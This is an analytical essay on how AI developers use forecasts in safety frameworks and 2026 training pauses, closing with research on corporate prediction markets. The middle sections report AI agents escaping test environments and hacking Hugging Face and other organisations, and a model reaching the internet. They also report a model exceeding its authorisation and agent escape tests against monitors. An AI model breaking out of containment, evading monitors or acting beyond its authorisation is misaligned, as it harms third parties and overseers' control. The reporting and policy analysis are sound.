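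In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the buffer. It had finished its latest tests three days late, and it thought that teams on the three-month schedule were putting frequency ahead of quality. It also admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish a sixfold buffer. It wrote that the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about how large the buffer should be.

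Anthropic still needed a prediction, so its 2025 policy asked testers to make "informal forecasts" of how a model's results would change before the next full round of testing. They had to estimate how much better people would get at drawing out the model's abilities, and how well it would do on the same tasks next time. Anthropic hoped to improve these estimates enough to rely on them when judging risk.

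The current policy, version 3.4, has neither that requirement nor the fixed testing intervals, but its threshold for automated AI research does include a prediction. Anthropic can count the threshold as met if it expects AI to double the rate of progress and the trend seems likely to bring more acceleration, so it could act before anyone had measured a doubling. In July 2026, Anthropic added that a steady rate of progress wouldn't meet the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

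The 2025 policy is also relevant to the dispute about commissioned forecasts. Anthropic wrote that it chose which dangerous capabilities to prioritise partly from "input from expert forecasters", along with commissioned research, talks with specialists and internal discussion. This is a developer's own statement that forecasters contributed to its safety framework, evidence that the Forecasting Research Institute couldn't offer in public. However, Anthropic didn't name the forecasters or any capability that it would have left out without their input.

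OpenAI was at first the most explicit about forecasting. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks. The company planned to forecast how risks would develop so that it had time to prepare safety and security measures. The introduction to the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), refers instead to "tracking and preparing for" dangerous capabilities.

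The second version requires safeguards before release for models at the High level of danger, and during development too for models at the Critical level. OpenAI can wait until a model is finished to decide whether it is High, but to catch a Critical model in time it needs some idea, before training ends, of what the model will be able to do. The weaker language on forecasting therefore matters most for the Critical level. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the new version for connecting tests to safeguards more clearly. But it objected that OpenAI hadn't said how sure it must be that the safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

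Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the clearest link between a forecast and an action. Since February 2025, the company has set an "alert threshold" on its tests to flag when a dangerous level of capability might be reached before the next round of testing. If progress is too fast for that safety margin, the company can test more often or lower the threshold.

In the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025, Google DeepMind reported that the model had passed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but hadn't reached the dangerous level. The company thought revised models might reach that level within a few months, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

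This is some of the best public evidence that a forecast changed what a developer did. Google DeepMind had tied the action to the forecast in advance, the forecast came before the action, and the company's own staff made the forecast. The evidence would be stronger if the company had said how many people it moved or how much earlier the safeguards were ready. Its security staff were probably already worried about cyberattacks and might have sped up their work without the forecast.

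### Europe asks for dates

None of these frameworks requires a company to estimate when its models will become dangerous, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) does. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, notes, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Signatories must divide each major risk into tiers of increasing danger and estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may draw on surveys and combined forecasts produced with other developers. The code also lists forecasts of compute use and algorithmic efficiency among the evidence companies can use to analyse a risk.

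A probability distribution is more useful than a single date for deciding when to start work on safeguards. Suppose a company sees a 20% chance of reaching the next tier by March, 50% by September and 80% by the following June, and the safeguards take eight months. If it aims to finish them by September, it will start in January and have a 50% chance of being late. If it will accept only a 20% chance of being late, it must finish by March, so it must start the previous July. The forecast is the same in both cases, but the lower tolerance for risk makes the start date six months earlier.

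The public is unlikely to see these estimates. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it. They have to publish only a summary, and only "as necessary", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a summary published in May 2026, describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, for biological and other weapons, and for loss of control over AI, but gives no date for reaching any of them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework gives no such dates either. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for developers to adapt. It has a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers, but it is a template rather than a forecast. No developer appears to have published its own estimate of these dates.

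Companies have understandable reasons for not publishing these estimates. Rivals could infer how a company's next model is progressing from the date it expects its models to reach a new tier, and a wrong estimate could be embarrassing. Publishing each estimate a year late would avoid most of the first problem and still let outsiders check its accuracy. For now, only regulators can check these estimates, and only for developers that follow the code.

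### Promises that depend on a rival

Some commitments require a company to predict what its competitors will do. The best known is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing AGI could become a race with no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

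This trigger is a forecast with a probability and a deadline, so it is more precise than most of what came later. But OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements and didn't state in the Charter who would estimate the probability.

It is unclear whether the trigger might apply to Anthropic. Dario Amodei gives a 50% chance of a "country of geniuses" within three years, so his chance for two years must be lower, unless he thought the third year added nothing. The AI Futures Project's November forecast falls within two years, but it concerns an AI that does AI research, not AGI. OpenAI could also dispute that Anthropic is safety-conscious enough, or that it is ahead.

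The last of these conditions probably matters most. If two companies are level and each has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, both have better-than-even odds, but neither has reason to think the other will get there first. The clause therefore applies only when OpenAI believes it is losing. Its executives would have to conclude this while asking investors for hundreds of billions of dollars, which gives them a strong incentive to see the race as close.

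In 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Anthropic also changed how its commitments depend on its rivals. In its 2025 policy, it pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. For example, if a model in training became capable enough to need ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until it had that security. The company already said it might lower its requirements if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause.

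Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, tests had been less conclusive than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but these tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, partly because better models were available by the time it finished. Second, governments had acted slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest safety requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that nobody could yet achieve the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers.

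The original policy had relied on a political forecast. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, the danger would be clear to the world and governments would help. It no longer expected this to happen by itself. It also feared that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It wrote that this situation hadn't arisen yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

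Anthropic therefore changed its policy partly because of a forecast, as it acknowledges. The forecast also suited its commercial interests, because a company that may have to stop training is harder to finance, so it is hard to tell how much the forecast influenced the decision. Internal drafts from before the rewrite would help, especially if they showed whether anyone had estimated how long a pause would last or how quickly rivals would catch up.

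The timing looks awkward because, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Under the old policy, if Anthropic couldn't rule this out, it had to treat the model as having passed the threshold. That threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models, but it didn't require a pause. A pause was more likely at the next threshold, which required security against state-level attackers.

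Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had reviewed a draft of the new policy. He told TIME that the change was understandable, but he worried about losing thresholds that could work as tripwires. Without them, he thought, the danger might rise slowly without ever setting off an alarm. He also took the change as evidence that society isn't prepared for catastrophic risks from AI.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes in Anthropic's favour that it didn't lower any existing protections. The new policy also requires regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals pose the same risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These measures don't resolve Painter's worry, since a board can approve a long series of small increases in risk.

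The new policy does include some promises to delay development, but they apply only to models that pass Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and they depend on what rivals are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has "clear evidence" that no rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
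| It has "strong evidence" that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it does |
| A rival is close behind and has weak protections | No delay |
| It can't tell which situation it is in | To use its best judgement |

Anthropic adds that it remains free to pause in any situation and would strongly consider doing so. But in the third row, which describes the race that people worried about AI safety fear most, the company decides for itself whether to pause. The promise in the first row also depends on a confident forecast about a competitor. If Anthropic thought there was a 70% chance that nobody would catch up within a year, that would be hard to call clear evidence.

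### "Cannot rule out"

When developers judge their own models, uncertainty instead makes them more cautious. The most prominent example came on 7 August 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests over the previous few days.

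A model counts as Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working attacks on them. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI announced only that it was no longer confident that Astra was below that threshold.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says that a poor result on the company's standard tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but a good result doesn't prove that the model is above it. OpenAI also regards any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people may later find better tools and techniques for using the model. If the company can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it, even without direct evidence. Anthropic's 2025 policy had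 much the same rule, which the company applied when it activated ASL-3.

The rule makes sense because wrongly releasing a model could do much more harm than wrongly restricting one. OpenAI loses some revenue and annoys some customers if it restricts a model that turns out to be less dangerous, but if it releases a Critical model without adequate protections, criminals could use it to attack hospitals or power grids before anyone can withdraw it. Even a fairly small chance that Astra was Critical could therefore justify restrictions.

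After this judgement, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, Reuters reported that day. The company reached a firm conclusion more than three weeks later, on 1 September, when it named Astra its first model at the Critical level. Two days after that, it began a limited release in which, according to Axios, only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

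OpenAI had much less time to prepare than the warning-margin example assumes. It first treated a model as High for cyber on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and it did so as a precaution. The "cannot rule out" judgement came only six months later. If the safeguards for a Critical model took eight months to build, OpenAI would have been two months late even if it had started on the day of that release.

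OpenAI had also put off deciding what safeguards a Critical model would need. Its 2025 framework required it to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Anthropic had likewise left its higher safety levels largely undefined, hoping to define them when it knew more about the models. The missing forecasts matter because waiting is risky if the next level is six months away. If it is years away, waiting is reasonable, since safeguards designed too early may not fit the models that arrive.

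OpenAI's announcement doesn't show whether the company had expected Astra to come so close to Critical. It describes new test results, which even a company with a good forecast would have waited for before making the judgement. The estimate that the EU asks for would be more informative. OpenAI (2026) published its summary for European regulators on 28 May, ten weeks before the announcement, and the top cyber tier in that summary is defined almost identically to Critical. If OpenAI followed the code in full, the AI Office has the company's estimate of when one of its models would reach that tier.

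## Was it forecasts or incidents that led developers to slow down in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training some of their most capable models in 2026. People had warned the companies' leaders about such models for years, so the delays are a test of whether developers act on warnings before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI mostly acted after its AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's longest training delay is more likely to have been based on a forecast, though it also came after the break-ins.

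| Date | Forecast or event | What the developer did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic forecasts that AI will do more and more of AI research | Said it would expect to slow down if rivals verifiably did too | Society and safety research need time to keep up |
| July–August | OpenAI's agents break into outside systems during a test, and Astra may have dangerous cyber abilities | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run | Both |
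| July–August | Anthropic finds that Claude broke into three organisations during tests | Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | To improve alignment and security |
| 12 September | Amodei forecasts far more damaging incidents within 6–12 months | Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company | Faster progress and the OpenAI incident |
| 20 September | An OpenAI research model gets onto the internet | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | To strengthen its defences |
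| 28 September | OpenAI's researchers raise concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved the release | Unauthorised behaviour |
| 30 November (date announced) | No incident, according to Amodei | Anthropic delayed its next model's training from November to January | A higher standard of alignment and security |

### What Anthropic predicted in June

In June, a month before the OpenAI incident, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published a forecast in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor, hadn't happened yet but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

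The evidence came partly from inside Anthropic. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about 3-fold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Claude was weaker at deciding what to work on. In 129 cases where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64% of the time, but when the researcher had chosen well, Claude models suggested a better one only about 20% of the time.

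Favaro and Clark described three possible futures. In the first, which they thought unlikely, progress stalls because research judgement doesn't improve with scale or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, which they thought was probably where things were heading, AI does most of the work while people still choose the research directions and check the results. In the third, AI builds its successors without people, and the speed of progress depends on compute.

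The work that people still do limits the speed of progress in the second future. Engineers call this Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and *s* is how much faster it makes that share. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could only make research five times as fast, because people would still do the other 20% at the old speed. This limit does not apply in the third future.

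Anthropic concluded that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. It expected to slow down if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. But it wrote that a coordinated pause would require agreement among several developers in more than one country, ways to check that each had stopped, and rules for what starts and ends a pause. A company could immediately pause on its own, but Anthropic thought this would mainly change who was in the lead. In February, it had dropped its own pledge to pause.

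The forecast therefore led to a research programme and a conditional promise, but not to a slowdown. The blog Tech Trenches called the promise "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that some rival would always carry on.

According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months by doing so. This is some evidence that a developer will give up an advantage before a public incident. However, Anthropic delayed only the model's release and was already using it for research. In March, it polled its research staff about how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, and the median answer was about four times as much as without AI.

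### OpenAI's pauses

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible.

OpenAI says it immediately paused some uses of its frontier models in its research systems. On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the pause followed both the incident and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical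 level for cyber.

The order of events helps separate the two causes. OpenAI's first restrictions came straight after the incident and more than two weeks before it judged that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities, so the incident is enough to explain them. Either cause could explain why it held back the largest run, which it later said it had restarted on 28 August. OpenAI also faced outside pressure. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes increased scrutiny of the whole industry after models escaped their test environments. Hugging Face's discovery also meant OpenAI couldn't have kept the matter private.

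September's pause is easier to explain. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting on 1 October. OpenAI said the agents hadn't found an easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

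A long-range forecast isn't needed to explain OpenAI's pause, because the company had a problem to fix and resumed after making repairs. It is less certain how complete those repairs were. On 22 October, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research described several other weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

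During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI researchers. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

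OpenAI shelved this model because of a warning, not because it had harmed customers. But the warning came from tests of the finished model shortly before its planned release, after two months in which OpenAI had seen what such behaviour could lead to. The same test results might not have stopped a release in the spring. OpenAI has since continued the series with GPT-6.2 Astra.

An incident doesn't always lead to a pause. KTVU also lists a hack by Meta's Muse model during a security test, which Meta disclosed in August, and three by Google's Gemini. The Gemini hacks happened in May, but Google disclosed them only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Neither company appears to have announced a training pause in response.

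### Why Amodei called for a slower pace

After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. At the end of August, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These incidents probably best explain the pause, just as OpenAI's incidents best explain its pauses.

Amodei's argument for slowing the whole industry went further. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had already compared politicians to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

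 He thought that political institutions were moving far too slowly for AI, but he wasn't yet calling on developers to wait for them.

Some of the pressure to slow down came from employees. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from staff at frontier developers, asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The forecasters behind *AI 2027* responded in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They took pacing to mean controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a stated level of capability, and suggested that it might be good to start with regulation inside the United States. Amodei later adopted the letter's phrase and linked to it, which shows that he knew of the letter but not that it changed his mind.

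*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned group could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

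This argument needs both the incident and the forecast, because it concerns expected damage:

expected damage = chance of a similar incident × damage the agents could do

The incident was evidence about the first factor, while the forecast was about the second, which was still small in July. Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. Without the forecast, the incident would have been a reason to repair a test environment, as OpenAI did. The incident also made the forecast harder to dismiss as speculation about how agents might behave.

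Amodei's forecast has a date but no probability, and the word "could" makes it hard to prove wrong. If no such attack has happened by September 2027, he can still say that AI was capable of one.

He also said he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because he didn't see what anyone would have done with the extra time. Models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. The same forecast of danger can therefore justify a delay at one time but not another, depending on what researchers could do with the extra time.

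Five days after the essay, Anthropic published a measure of the acceleration, its R&D Automation Index. In its May research agenda, Anthropic had asked whether measurements of AI research could give early warning of recursive self-improvement, and the index is one attempt at such a measurement. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. These figures call for caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

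The index is a measurement, so forecasting from it requires an assumption about the trend. If the share rises by another 25 percentage points in six months, Claude will lead 51% of the work in February 2027. If the *odds* that Claude leads a piece of work grow by the same factor as before, the share will be about 92%. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which assumption is right. The index also can't have persuaded anyone outside Anthropic before the essay, though Amodei may well have seen the data earlier.

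### A delay without an incident

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the delay wasn't due to any incident or credible concern about one. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than were in place at the time.

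The company reassigned staff as well as changing its schedule. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued, which made up for some of the lost time.

This is the best evidence from 2026 that a forecast slowed a developer down. Anthropic had to predict what protection a future model would need because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Still, Amodei had written in September that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. An incident at a rival may have led Anthropic to raise its standards, even if its own incidents did not.

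Anthropic disclosed the delay in its share prospectus on 26 October, according to Tech Trenches. METR's study of how fast Anthropic was progressing came out on 5 November, and the AI Futures Project brought its forecast forward on 10 November, so neither publication can have prompted the decision. However, METR's researchers had been working inside Anthropic and may have shared early findings.

Six weeks is short compared with the danger Amodei described. It is 6–12% of the extra year or two that he thought could greatly reduce the risk. It is more costly in a race. Amodei put the lead of American developers over Chinese ones at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so six weeks would use up 12–23% of a lead that size. If time horizons double every four months, stopping all research for six weeks would also forgo this much growth:

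2^(1.4/4) ≈ 1.27

That is, the horizon would otherwise have become 27% longer. The real loss should be smaller because Anthropic didn't stop all research.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that depends even more on a forecast. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, explains that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make the wait 60 to 90 days at first. If each model has to help build the next, the wait limits how many generations can follow each other in a year:

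most generations in a year = 365 / days of waiting

A 14-day wait allows up to 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days allows four to six. The shorter wait wouldn't have prevented the July attack, and it would matter mainly in the third of the June futures, in which AI could build its successor in days. That makes it the clearest case of a developer adopting a rule because of something it had only forecast, although the rule will hardly slow Anthropic down at today's pace.

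### Who benefits from slowing down

A sceptic could accept these dates and still think that the forecasts mostly justified what the companies already wanted to do. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, who argues that slowing down suits developers financially. Each new model costs much more than the last, so investors can more easily see how a company will become profitable if it isn't spending everything on the next one.

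Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the November announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. An index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day and index funds had to buy the shares, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. Anthropic kept releasing products during the autumn, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it had since paused the general release of new frontier models.

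OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused great cost and delays to its research, and both it and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. Tech Trenches harshly criticizes Anthropic's motives but argues that the company really did move the date, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Commercial motives seem more likely to explain the timing and prominence of Anthropic's announcement than the delay itself.

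ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can hold back a model it is worried about without the others having to wait. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can hold back a release this way. But holding back releases gives less protection against the danger Amodei described, because agents can do damage during testing, before anyone has decided whether to release them.

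Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. UA.News notes that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company. President Trump was sceptical too. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain regulation that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this explanation, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, and lose power when the public starts paying attention.

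Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### What the developers carried out

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. By early December, they hadn't agreed on one. An agreement among rivals to slow down might break competition law, and UA.News reports that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether one would be legal.

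Anthropic has carried out one part of Amodei's plan by starting to work with evaluators who have much the same access as its employees. OpenAI has so far mostly made proposals. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under the proposal, according to UA.News, a developer would have to show that it had reliable safeguards for each level of capability before moving to the next. OpenAI suggested tracking capability with perplexity, another way of expressing a model's loss. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that developers calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

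OpenAI's training pauses are over, but Anthropic's delay is due to last until January, and Amodei has said he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with the progress on safety. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. The embedded evaluators could check that decision if Anthropic showed them its standard and the evidence that it had met that standard before pretraining began.

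## Why do organisations leave forecasts unused, and what makes them act?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly slowed down after incidents, although people had been forecasting the danger for years. Governments and other companies have long ignored forecasts they paid for, including some that turned out to be right.

### Information as a sign of competence

In 1981, Martha Feldman and James March, who studied how organisations make decisions, tried to explain why organisations collect so much information that they never use. Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) summarises their argument. Managers often look for supporting evidence after they have decided, or ask for a new report before using the last one, so they must have reasons for gathering information besides making better choices.

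Organisations leave some information unused for simple reasons. Nobody can read everything, and the people who collect information are often not the people who use it. Managers know that others will judge their decisions with hindsight, so they gather anything that might later look relevant. They also learn to distrust information from colleagues, who exaggerate to get their way. But Feldman and March thought there was also a subtler cause. People expect good managers to decide rationally, so a manager who commissions a lot of analysis looks competent whether or not it affects the decision.

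An AI developer could benefit in the same way from setting up a forecasting team. The team would make the company look responsible even if no executive read its work, so the team's existence is weak evidence that forecasts influence the company.

Internal politics can have a similar effect. *Ignorant Decision Making and Educated Inertia* presents a formal model of an organisation whose members disagree about its goals. In the model, leaders don't collect evidence when they can push a change through without it. When they can't get agreement, they collect a lot of evidence to try to win people over, but often the change still doesn't happen.

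### Bold forecasts and forgotten cases

Even people who want a good forecast may ignore the most useful evidence. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision-makers tend to treat each problem as unique and base their forecasts on their own plan and how they imagine it unfolding. They called this the inside view. The outside view starts from what happened in similar cases and is usually less optimistic.

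Daniel Kahneman described a team he belonged to in the 1970s that was writing a school curriculum on decision-making. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team ignored this forecast and finished eight years later.

Treating each problem as unique can also make people too cautious. Suppose a bet has a 50% chance of winning $200 and a 50% chance of losing $100. Many people would refuse it because they might lose. But someone who takes ten such bets loses money overall only by winning three or fewer of them:

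chance of an overall loss = (1 + 10 + 45 + 120) / 1,024 ≈ 17%

A developer can pool risks like this across hundreds of small experiments, but not across one enormous data centre. If Kahneman and Lovallo are right, the developer's managers will tend to be too timid about the experiments and too optimistic about the data centre.

Lovallo and Kahneman later added that organisational pressure makes forecasts even more optimistic, and that managers tend to neglect what their competitors will do. AI developers seem unlikely to forget their competitors, but they may be more prone to treating their work as unique, because no one has built their next model before. They do have past experience with safeguards, however. Anthropic took seven months to activate its ASL-3 safeguards after publishing the plans, and that is a better starting point than an engineer's schedule for estimating how long the next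 level will take.

### Prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch

Some companies have tried to get honest forecasts by running prediction markets for their employees. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens sells for 70 cents, the traders as a group think the event is about 70% likely. The companies hope employees will reveal through their bets what they wouldn't tell their boss.

In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied three of the largest such markets. Bo Cowgill helped create Google's before he became an economist.

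| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Who could bet | All employees | Marketing, engineering and design staff | 58 chosen employees |
| Number who did | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Main subjects | Quarterly company goals | Weekly car sales, new car features | Economic data, prices, politics |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 of prizes a quarter | Raffle for $100 gift certificates | Recognition for the best traders |
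| Squared error compared with experts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8–9% lower |

The comparison with experts is most meaningful at Ford, which employs people to forecast weekly sales because it needs the numbers to plan production. The market's squared error there was 26% lower than the expert's, so its typical miss was about 14% smaller (√0.74 ≈ 0.86). But with only 78 forecasts, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the market and the expert were equally good. The statistical evidence from Google and Koch is stronger, but the "experts" there were people who had set the ranges employees could bet on, and they may have put less effort into their forecasts.

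Google's prediction markets were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time. Contracts that paid out if a project met its deadline were overpriced by roughly 24 percentage points, after allowing for another pricing error. People tended to bet on the success of projects that they or their friends worked on, and new hires were also more optimistic. Experienced traders made money by betting against these groups, and the bias had mostly gone by the end of the period studied. Ford's market in car features was also too optimistic, though the abstract of the published version of the study, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), mentions this bias only at Google.

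Each company's employees knew things that its official forecasts missed, and small prizes were enough to get them to reveal what they knew. Managers also acted on some of the employees' forecasts. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and employees had bet heavily that it would fail again. A senior executive told a company meeting that Google had looked into the problem and changed its plans, and it made the hire that quarter. Ford said in a press release that it had dropped an in-car vacuum cleaner and a branded bicycle carrier because of trading in its prediction market.

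### Why few companies kept their markets

Robin Hanson, one of the best-known advocates of prediction markets, objected to economists' praise for these results. *corporate prediction markets aggregate* (2015) reports his comment that whether the markets "worked" depends on what the word means, since the companies had discontinued them.

Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021), in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, assessed prediction markets for Upstart, a company that uses AI to make lending decisions and was considering a market of its own. They set out several conditions for such a market. It has to be cheap to create and maintain, and each question must be worth more to decision-makers than it costs to write and forecast. Employees must want to take part, and the market mustn't do too much damage to morale or to relations between colleagues. A company that can't meet these conditions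 has simpler options, such as surveys, interviews or an internal forecasting competition.

The conditions are hard to meet together. A question like "Will we launch by June?" is easy to write and attracts traders, but the manager in charge may already know the answer. A question that could change the company's strategy takes more work to write, and fewer employees know enough to answer it.

Low participation doesn't explain every case. Google closed its first prediction market in 2011 and started another in April 2020. Dan Schwarz, who founded the second market, writes in Asterisk (2024) that about 15,000 employees had placed a bet on it by late 2022, and that it had more monthly traders than Metaculus, where he later worked.

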